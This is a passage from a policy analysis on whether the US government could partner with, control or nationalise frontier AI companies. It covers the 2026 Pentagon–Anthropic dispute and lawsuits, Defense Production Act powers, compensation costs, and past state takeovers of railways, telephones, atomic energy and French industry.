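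They argue that rivalry with China makes such generosity hard to question, because anyone who wants to restrain the companies appears to be helping Beijing. The AI Now Institute argues elsewhere that this makes the firms too strategically important to be allowed to fail. The Climate and Community Institute calls the result "a corporate takeover of state capacity" and blames government purchasing, weak antitrust enforcement and officials who move between industry and government.

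Glickman and her co-authors' main precedent is the computer chip industry. When Japanese firms began to overtake American chipmakers around 1980, the American firms asked Washington for help, citing national security. Three administrations gave them subsidies, antitrust exemptions and favourable trade deals. In 1986 the Reagan administration threatened sanctions to secure 20% of the Japanese market for American producers. The critics argue that this support, with little oversight, let Intel dominate the industry and then stagnate, until the government took a stake in the company in 2025.

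The precedent is a good warning against unconditional help, though it doesn't show that public support makes companies stagnate. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital, and TSMC went on to overtake Intel. Some of the article's claims about AI also look less plausible now. In April 2026 the three critics wrote that AI firms were struggling to build a business selling to other companies, and that only the US government could underwrite the industry on the scale it needed. Private investors have since rushed to buy Anthropic's shares. But a profitable company can capture its regulator as easily as a struggling one, and probably more easily.

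Defenders of partnership can answer that government should attach conditions to its help. Under the exchange that Stix and colleagues propose, a company that refused to disclose its internal systems would get no energy or extra security. Government also has some power over the industry. As Glickman and colleagues themselves note, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

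That answer is reasonable in principle, but it depends on who negotiates the conditions. An official who owns shares in the companies, or hopes to work for one, will probably negotiate weak conditions. Rules against such conflicts of interest, and publication of the terms, would therefore do more to prevent capture than general promises of accountability.

Joint ventures and security subsidies are the designs most exposed to this criticism because they transfer the most public resources. Joint ventures are the worse of the two, since they could leave the government with a single partner and no competitor to turn to. Testing transfers much less, but its independence can still suffer. Scale AI was the first outside firm that the AI Safety Institute authorised to test models for it, and its main business is supplying training data for AI.

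A company may capture its embedded evaluators, who depend on it for access and perhaps for money. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, although OpenAI disputes this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. A speed limit that the leading companies designed together could protect both the public and their lead.

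### Whether partnership would slide into state control

The opposite fear is that government would gradually turn a partnership into control. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. Officials then suggested they might use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept their terms, which Fortune's AI editor called a kind of "soft nationalization", according to Cassel. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's idea of a 5% government stake came to light days after Washington delayed its GPT-5.6 model, though the timing does not prove that the delay caused the offer.

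Dependence makes the slide possible. A lab that gets its electricity, staff clearances and a large share of its income from the state cannot easily refuse a new demand, even one outside the original agreement. Pressure can also come from customers rather than officials. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated businesses could treat government testing as a seal of inspection. If large customers refused to buy untested models, a company would in practice have to accept a test that was still legally voluntary.

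Defenders reply that staying out of a partnership would not protect a company. The government could still restrict its exports, investigate it or invoke the Defense Production Act. A written agreement at least sets out what officials may ask for, and a company can ask a court to enforce it. This argument is strongest when the agreement has a fixed term and limits the government as well as the company. It is much weaker if officials can punish a refusal using a power the agreement does not mention.

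Slippage is also less alarming when it produces a sensible result. If a voluntary testing scheme became compulsory, government would gain the power to stop a dangerous release. The worry should be greatest when the new power has no legal limits, or when officials use a power they gained for safety in an unrelated dispute.

Belfield's plan for a joint venture includes something like this slide. If the project succeeds, it would later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might sell it their best chips first, and eventually sell them to nobody else for a set period. A company that could not buy chips outside the project would have no real choice about joining, so the venture would lose the willing participation that was Belfield's main argument for it.

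Embedded evaluators from private organisations carry the least risk of state control, because government has no direct role. Giving these evaluators the powers of bank examiners would make them harder for companies to capture, but would also give the state a permanent presence inside each lab. Government-supplied security carries a level of risk between these two. Classified warnings don't oblige a company to do anything, but officials who can withdraw its researchers' clearances can interrupt its work.

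Defence contracting is open to both criticisms, and the number of suppliers affects which one matters more. If only one company can provide a model the military needs, that company can set the terms. With several suppliers, the government can replace any one that refuses, as it showed when it signed with OpenAI during the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had found a compromise that kept the limits at issue. But a company that insists on a limit now knows that a competitor may be willing to take the work without that limit.

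## Whether the US government could lawfully take control, and at what price

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the military's terms. The lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far of how American judges would treat an attempt to take control of an AI company.

### The dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for government users was looser than its commercial one, and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of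 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person controlling them.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal weapons. It argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon answered that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

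On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the designation treats a company as a danger to national security and the DPA treats it as essential.

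Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

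### Two lawsuits with different results

Hegseth relied on two purchasing laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
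| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won on 25 September |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that officials had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had no authority to order military contractors to boycott it. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update instead. Lin's ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier.

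The court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential and in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

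National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the September ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the law's sense, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to retaliate for its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even lawful restrictions applied in good faith.

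ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Katsas and his colleague in the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, because her case concerned a different law. But the two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The Constitution protects the company if the Pentagon was retaliating against speech, but the company has much less protection if the Pentagon was reacting to the company's insistence on its own contract terms.

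The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Hegseth's wider boycott remains void. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government needed to win only one of the cases to create risks for businesses that rely on Claude.

Both cases continue. The government's appeal in California was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in the Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably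 take the case. He notes that it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little basis for a prediction.

The two purchasing laws let the government stop buying from Anthropic, and stop some others from buying on its behalf, but they give it no control over the company. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the DPA, so the courts did not have to decide whether that would have been lawful.

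### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 let the president requisition property needed for national defence, in return for compensation. That power lapsed in 1953, and Congress repealed the text in 2009. Spencer Ackerman's proposal to use the DPA for confiscation therefore relies on a power the act no longer contains.

The strongest remaining power is the priority order, which a company must accept and fill before its other work. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to a year in prison. But the rules for most industrial orders let a supplier reject an order for something it does not normally supply.

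Much would then depend on whether the Pentagon was ordering an existing product or a new one. The Pentagon could argue that it wanted the Claude that Anthropic already sold, without two contract terms. Anthropic could answer that it has never offered a model for controlling lethal weapons. The Pentagon's argument would be fairly strong if the restrictions existed only in the contract, and Judge Lin found that the usage policy was a "purely contractual limit". It would be weaker if the model refused a task, because Anthropic would have to train a different model.

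A priority order is an order for goods or services, so it would not let officials appoint Anthropic's directors, own the model weights or decide which models the company released to the public. The act's power to allocate chips is more threatening because it might stop a lab from training new models, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggested.

The act also lets the government demand information by requiring reports, inspecting records and taking testimony. President Biden used this power in 2023 to collect safety-test results. Officials can use it to learn how large a training run is or what a model can do, but it gives them no right to use the model or halt the run. Demanding the weights themselves would require a very broad reading of the power, because the government would be using a reporting requirement to acquire the company's main asset.

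Another section of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government and gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they follow those agreements. Trump invoked this section in June 2026 to increase munitions production, CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. AI labs could use a similar agreement to coordinate their security, but none would be required to join.

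Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an order to an AI company would be valid only if the relevant power was in force when the order was issued. The June invocation is poor evidence that these powers are in force, because the section on voluntary agreements is permanent. On 22 October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that DPA money was going to projects including a gas pipeline. That suggests the act's funding powers are still in force, though agencies can sometimes spend money after the power that provided it has expired. It is weaker evidence about priority orders, which rest on a different part of the act.

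Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defence. He objects mainly to subsidies, which the companies receiving them have no reason to challenge in court. An AI lab would have strong reason to challenge a compulsory order, so past tolerance of broad readings may be a poor guide to what judges would allow.

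### Emergency powers, patents and an old seizure law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. It applies to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could use it to freeze a foreign investor's shares in an AI company or stop a sale to a foreign buyer.

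Freezing property does not transfer ownership, however. The act allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part or helped. The fighting between the United States and Iran in 2026 would not justify seizing an American lab. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the president could not use it to impose tariffs. Bostrom hoped that foreign shareholders would help protect an AI company, but the act applies more easily to their shares than to any other part of the company.

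A separate law covers patents. If the government uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can sue it for reasonable compensation but cannot make it stop. The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its consent, so a rival lab could use Anthropic's patented methods in a Pentagon project. The law is of limited help to the government because getting a patent means publishing the method, and labs prefer to keep their most valuable methods secret. The law also doesn't require a company to disclose a secret or hand over its weights.

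The Selective Service Act of 1948, which revived the military draft, still gives the government an actual power of seizure. The president may place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the government may take over its plant and operate it, but must pay fair compensation. Congress wrote the law for factories and mines, so government lawyers would have to persuade a court that a model is an "article", that a lab is a "plant", and that a system with millions of civilian users meets the requirement of exclusive military use. A specialised model such as Claude Gov might meet that last requirement more easily than the public version of Claude.

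### Seizure by presidential order

A president might claim that the Constitution allows a seizure without a statute. President Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War. Hours before a planned strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

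Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that neither allowed the seizure. Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
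2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he must rely on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize property, and Truman had not followed them. One of those laws was the DPA, which then still included a requisition power. Truman's lawyers said its procedures were too slow for the crisis.

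Seizing an AI lab by presidential order would probably belong in the third category too. Congress gave the president a general power to requisition property, let it lapse and then repealed it, while keeping narrower powers with conditions attached. The government's best reply would be that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding its use, and that Congress has passed no law on who should control superintelligence. If a court agreed, the seizure would fall in the second category. The government would also cite the D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere in wartime, but the Supreme Court ruled against Truman during the Korean War.

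Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* in the California case and lost on that point. Judge Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using Claude. The steel companies had a much easier argument, because Truman took possession of private businesses, whereas Trump was directing what federal agencies could use. A seized AI company would be in much the same position as the steel companies.

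A well-informed government lawyer would avoid the word "seizure" and present the takeover as a series of orders under the Defense Production Act, to claim that the president was acting with Congress's authorisation, the first category in Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence. Judges would then have to decide whether the orders, taken together, went beyond what Congress had allowed.

Courts may also struggle to undo a seizure. The steel companies got their mills back 55 days after Truman took them. Anthropic won its first injunction only 17 days after suing, but officials could copy a model's weights much faster than that. The researchers would be free to leave, but a judge who ordered the government to delete every copy of the weights would find it hard to check that it had done so on a classified network.

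### What Congress could do

Congress could authorise a takeover. A taking must be for "public use", which the Supreme Court interprets very broadly, and national defence would easily qualify. Congress would still have to pay compensation and comply with the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people or organisations without a trial. A law that took over every lab above some threshold and paid the owners would be fairly safe, and safer than one that took only Anthropic after months of presidential attacks on it.

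Two Senate texts mention "potential nationalization", but even if Congress passed one of them, it would have to vote again before anyone could nationalise a company. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The second is a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Neither has become law, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

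Senator Bernie Sanders's bill raises a different constitutional problem, because it would take half of each company's shares and calls this a tax. The government owes no compensation for a tax, but companies would argue that a compulsory transfer of shares with voting rights and board seats is a taking. They could also argue that a tax on owning property must be apportioned among the states by population, which this one is not. If a court agreed that it was a taking, the government would owe about $750 billion for half of Anthropic alone, at the company's listing value.

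### The price of buying the companies

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally measure this by market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Compensation is based on the owner's loss, so the government doesn't have to pay extra even if a model would be especially useful to the military.

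Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, and its shares opened at a price that valued it above $2 trillion before falling back. OpenAI has no market price, but investors valued it at about $852 billion in March, and its owners would ask for more now. The table compares several possible totals with the roughly $7 trillion that the federal government spent in fiscal year 2025.

| Assumption | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total | Share of a year's federal spending |
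|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing value and March valuation | $1.5 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $2.35 trillion | 34% |
| Anthropic at $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $2.85 trillion | 41% |
| OpenAI worth as much as Anthropic at listing | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $3 trillion | 43% |
| The same values, with a 30% premium for control | $1.95 trillion | $1.95 trillion | $3.9 trillion | 56% |

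The premium in the last row is an assumption. Buyers of whole companies usually pay more per share than the market price, and the owners would argue that just compensation should include the difference. Even without the premium, Anthropic alone would cost as much as the record $1.5 trillion defence budget that CBS News says the administration wants.

The government could borrow the $2.35 trillion, which would cost $94 billion a year at an interest rate of 4%. It might later sell the two companies, so it could lose much less than the purchase price or even make a profit. Anthropic's $895 billion of computing commitments would not simply add to the price, because investors already account for them when valuing the shares.

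The government might not need to buy every share. If Congress took only Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares, the government would control the company and investors would keep the profits.

A share that earns nothing and that its holder cannot freely sell has no obvious market price, so the government would offer very little. The founders could reply that many buyers would pay billions for control of Anthropic. Ordinary shareholders might also sue if their shares lost value, but the government could argue that it had taken nothing from them. Taking these shares would probably be the cheapest lawful way to gain control of Anthropic, though also one of the most heavily litigated.

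A temporary takeover would cost the government less than buying the company but more than rent. During the Second World War the US Army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the government owed the owners for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. An AI company whose business customers moved to a competitor during a takeover could make the same claim.

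### Pricing a laboratory inside a larger company

Google DeepMind has no share price. An appraiser could compare it with Anthropic or OpenAI, but those companies sell models to outsiders, while much of DeepMind's work improves Google's own search, advertising and cloud products. The appraiser could forecast DeepMind's income instead, but would have to guess how much of Google's revenue came from DeepMind's work. The cost of rebuilding DeepMind would also be a poor measure of its value, because its staff could not be reassembled with money alone.

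When the government takes part of a piece of land, it usually owes the owner for damage to the rest as well. Alphabet would want the same principle applied if the government took DeepMind. Suppose a buyer would pay $800 billion for DeepMind alone, but losing it would reduce Alphabet's market value by $1.2 trillion. The government would offer $800 billion, and Alphabet would claim $1.2 trillion. These numbers are invented, but it is easy to imagine a dispute of this size.

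DeepMind also runs on Google's chips and data centres. If the government took only the laboratory, it would have to rent them from Alphabet or requisition them separately.

### Whether a threat of seizure could lower the price

A threat to seize a company might make its shares fall, but the Supreme Court said in 1961 that a public authority cannot depress the value of property by threatening to take it and then pay the lower price. A court would try to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the threat. Excluding the government's effect on the price can also reduce what owners receive. In a 1949 case about a tugboat that the government had requisitioned during the Second World War, the Court held that the government need not pay for a rise in value caused by its own demand.

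The estimate would be difficult for an AI company, whose valuation can move by hundreds of billions of dollars for other reasons. According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it.

Ordinary regulation is different, because a buyer pays less for a business that must obey costly rules. Suppose officials restricted Anthropic's foreign sales for genuine security reasons, and the company's value fell by 30% from $1.5 trillion. If the government nationalised it a year later, it might pay $450 billion less. The owners would try to prove that the restriction had been part of a plan to take the company. Public threats by officials would help them, since Judge Lin rejected the Pentagon's reasons partly on the basis of what officials had said and done at the time.

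The government might pay less still if it took control of a lab's suppliers rather than the lab itself. During the First World War it requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output. The Omnia Commercial Company, which had a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply, received nothing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract. If a president used the DPA to redirect the computers that Anthropic rents, the government would pay the machines' owners for using them. Anthropic could argue that officials had meant to destroy its business, but under the Omnia ruling it might receive nothing for the lost contract.

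## What happened when governments took over strategic industries

A takeover of an AI company could work badly even if it survived every lawsuit. Five past cases can't establish a general rule, but they show what officials gained and lost by taking control. The United States took over its railways and telephones during the First World War. During the Second, it built an atomic industry in secret, which it then kept as a state monopoly. France bought much of its industry and banking in 1982. In 2020, the United States paid private companies to develop vaccines quickly.

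### American railways, 1917 to 1920

The railways were short of money well before the war. Their costs were rising, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, was reluctant to let them charge more. Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, records that their net operating income fell from $805 million in 1910 to $679 million in 1915, and that most of them cut back on new track and equipment before war orders overloaded them.

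American railway companies first tried to coordinate their trains voluntarily through a joint board. This worked for a few months, but by early November 1917 more than 180,000 loaded cars stood at East Coast ports while shippers elsewhere were short of 148,000 empty ones, according to Michael Martorelli in Financial History (2024). The board was also unsure whether antitrust law allowed competitors to cooperate so closely. The Interstate Commerce Commission told Congress that voluntary action would never be enough, and that the government could either suspend most antitrust law and help the railways operate as one company, or take possession of them. President Wilson took possession on 26 December.

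The government took control of the railways, but shareholders still owned them. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who ran the system, knew that his officials could not direct two million railway workers, so he made experienced railway managers his regional directors and told them to stop serving their own companies. Congress guaranteed each company its average net operating income for the three years to June 1917. It also promised to keep the property in good repair and to return it within 21 months of a peace treaty.

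For the first eleven months the arrangement did what the government wanted. McAdoo's managers pooled the cars, ignored shippers' preferred routes and ran two companies' single tracks as one double track. They let freight depart only after someone at the destination had confirmed that it could be unloaded promptly. A year after the worst of the car shortage there was a mild surplus, and the railways had carried more than 6.4 million soldiers. Cunningham says the railways provided more transport in 1918 than in any earlier year.

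Government control of the railways became harder once the war ended. Shippers wanted their old routes back, engine-house workers went on strike, and the government refused to raise rates again although costs had gone up. Cunningham (1921) found in *The Railroads under Government Operation* that the government spent enough on maintenance when measured in dollars, but not when measured in physical units. McAdoo asked for five more years of control, but Congress declined, and the companies got their railways back on 1 March 1920.

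According to the official estimate reported in *Time*, expenses exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over 26 months, and guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after the government returned the railways cost another $536 million. The total was about $1.66 billion, or more than $25 billion at today's prices. The companies also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance. The agency that had run the railways spent its later years settling accounts, and the government did not abolish it until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

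Part of the loss was a subsidy to shippers rather than waste, because the government was holding freight rates down although wages had risen. The most impressive result was the end of the congestion, which the government achieved by making competitors share their equipment. The commission's other remedy might have done the same without a takeover, but nobody tried it. AI companies that wanted to adopt common security precautions would face a similar antitrust problem, though they could already avoid it through voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

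The government also directed about $1.2 billion of investment in track and equipment. It chose projects to suit wartime traffic, and Cunningham notes that the companies later paid nearly all of the cost. If a government took over an AI lab and later returned it, the owners might likewise have to pay for secure data centres they would not otherwise have built.

### American telephones, 1918 to 1919

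The telephone system was still working when the US government took it over. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had long wanted public ownership of telephones and telegraphs, and he used the war to argue for it, telling Congress that government control would keep secrets from spies and prevent a damaging strike. President Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if telegraph workers struck, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). The House passed the measure authorising the takeover by 222 votes to 4. Wilson signed it on 16 July 1918 and used it six days later.

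About 53,000 telephone companies came under the Post Office, which had nobody to run them. Burleson told their staff to carry on under the same bosses, and from January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. AT&T, which owned the dominant Bell network, got a contract that protected its dividend of $8 a share and left the government with the risk of losses. *Government takeover of all telephone systems* (Galbi, 2010) concludes that managers kept effective control and gained federal power to raise prices.

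Burleson approved a charge for connecting new customers, which AT&T had wanted for years, and raised long-distance rates by about 20%. Local rates in the Bell system rose by about 14%. Consumer prices were rising by 17% a year, so the increases were fairly modest, but the public had expected telephone service to become cheaper once nobody was running it for profit.

Burleson lost other supporters too. He told workers in New England they could not strike against the government. State regulators went to court over the rate increases and lost. When the head of one cable company refused to merge its operations with a rival's, Burleson handed management of the cables to the rival. By June 1919 AT&T, the smaller companies, the state regulators and the unions all wanted government control to end, and Congress returned the system at midnight on 31 July. The Treasury paid AT&T about $9 million for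 its losses. Janson and Yoo say the independent telephone companies received $4 million, while Galbi gives $5.2 million for all the other telephone and telegraph companies.

The takeover's one lasting effect was to reduce competition between telephone companies. Burleson thought this competition wasteful, and he approved 34 mergers of competing operations in a single year. Janson and Yoo argue that he did more than AT&T's president to restore the company's monopoly. A government that controlled several AI labs might also merge them for efficiency, and it could not easily recreate the competition when it gave them back.

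Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run communications networks best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined and the network needs little new investment. AI meets none of these conditions. But one year of government control is a poor test of their claim about technology, because Burleson's troubles came from prices, wages and politics. The evidence on technology comes mainly from Europe, where state telephone agencies held back the telephone to protect their telegraphs.

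### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1998

People who want a government AI project often call for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In that programme, the Army took charge of a research effort that had grown too large for its civilian managers, bought land and moved the residents off it, and paid for everything. It had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. This was not a nationalisation, because there was no atomic industry to take over in 1942.

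Private contractors did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one uranium enrichment plant and Union Carbide ran another. Even the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bomb, operated under a contract with the University of California. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) shows that Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than 80% of the project's spending and Los Alamos for about 4%.

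*The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, describes how reluctant DuPont was to take on the Hanford reactors. Critics had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War, so it asked for only its costs and a one-dollar fee, and gave up any claim to patents. In September 1944, the first reactor shut itself down within a day or so of starting because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. The physicists had planned for 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers had insisted on room for 504 more, and filling these provided enough power to overcome the problem. If the government had relied on its own staff, it might well have built the smaller reactor.

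The state monopoly came after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the Army to a civilian commission. The Act made the government the owner of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. It also barred patents on atomic weapons and put information about the subject under strict secrecy. Companies still ran the plants. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, and Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge, but neither could own or sell the material it produced.

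Congress let private firms back in gradually:

- **1954:** Companies may build and own reactors under licence, but the government still owns the fuel.
- **1957:** The Price-Anderson Act limits what a reactor owner must pay after an accident. The government promises up to $500 million on top of private insurance.
- **1964:** Companies may own nuclear fuel.
- **1998:** The government sells its uranium enrichment business to investors.

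The monopoly supplied its one customer very well. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 1,700 in 1954, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Civilian nuclear power came more slowly. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at the end of 1957, more than a year after Britain's Calder Hall. State ownership does not by itself explain the delay, because the British government owned Calder Hall. America also had plenty of cheap coal, so its power companies had little reason to hurry.

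### France, 1982

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in 1981 on a programme that included large nationalisations. His Socialist government, which had Communist ministers, wanted to protect jobs, raise investment and have the state direct industry. No war or breakdown forced it to nationalise. This makes France the closest of the five cases to Senator Sanders's proposal for American AI companies.

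The government took over five large industrial groups, whose products included glass, aluminium, chemicals and electronics. It also planned to take over 36 banks and two financial holding companies, according to *Letter From Europe*, published in a socialist periodical. Watkins puts the industrial companies' workforce at 800,000 and notes that the state already held shares in some of them.

The estimated cost of compensation rose before the French government took over the companies. The government first offered shareholders compensation based on the past year's average share price, which it would have cost an estimated 25 billion francs to pay. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, wanted profits and assets counted too, and that raised the estimate to 40 billion, as the *Multinational Monitor* (1981) reported. The Constitutional Council then accepted nationalisation in principle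 but ruled that the compensation was still too low to respect property rights. Shareholders received bonds that the state would repay over 15 years. According to the *Multinational Monitor*, most of the companies' shares would have fallen sharply without the nationalisation, so some owners probably received more than their shares would otherwise have been worth.

Running the nationalised French companies cost much more than compensating their former owners. Vessillier's *Financial aspects of nationalisations* says compensation would cost almost 10 billion francs in 1983, while the enlarged commercial public sector needed more than 75 billion. Watkins gives 50 billion francs a year for compensation, which is hard to reconcile with Vessillier's figure and may be a total rather than an annual amount. The 75 billion overstates the burden of the 1982 purchases because it includes older state companies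 with deficits of their own. Still, a government that budgeted only for an AI company's shares would be making a serious mistake, given how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing.

Many of the industrial groups were making money again by the middle of the decade, after the state put in capital and let them close plants. The computer maker Bull did not recover. It lost billions of francs in the early 1990s, and in 1994 the European Commission approved about 11 billion francs of state aid for it. Bull is the French company most like an AI lab, because its products went out of date quickly and its strongest competitors were American. But privately owned European computer makers such as Nixdorf and Olivetti also fell behind, so state ownership can't fully explain Bull's decline.

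State control ended because voters elected a conservative majority in 1986, and the new government began selling the companies that autumn. The stock market crash of October 1987 interrupted the sales, which resumed in 1993, and most of the companies bought in 1982 were back in private hands by the end of the 1990s. A US government takeover of AI companies could easily be just as short-lived, since a new Congress and president might reverse it within four years.

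### Operation Warp Speed, 2020

In May 2020 the US government set out to have 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine ready by January 2021. Vaccines usually take years to develop, partly because a company will not build a factory until trials show that its product works. The government paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were running. It would lose its money if a vaccine failed, but a successful one would be available months earlier.

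The government committed well over $10 billion to contracts with competing companies, without taking shares or factories. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies. Moderna received money for development as well as orders. Pfizer, which developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, refused American development money because it wanted to keep its scientists free of bureaucracy. But it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. The programme also involved some compulsion, as officials used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies.

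Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Production was slower than planned. The Government Accountability Office (2021), in *Operation Warp Speed*, counted 63.7 million doses released by the end of January, about a fifth of the original goal. Several of the other vaccines the government backed were authorised late or not at all. AstraZeneca's never received American authorisation, and Novavax's did not receive it until July 2022.

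The Biden administration absorbed the programme into its wider Covid response in 2021, and the companies kept ownership of their vaccines. The public received doses but no share of later profits. By autumn 2023 Pfizer was asking about $120 a dose on the commercial market, compared with $19.50 in its first government contract. Supporters of public ownership could reasonably argue that taxpayers should have bargained for more.

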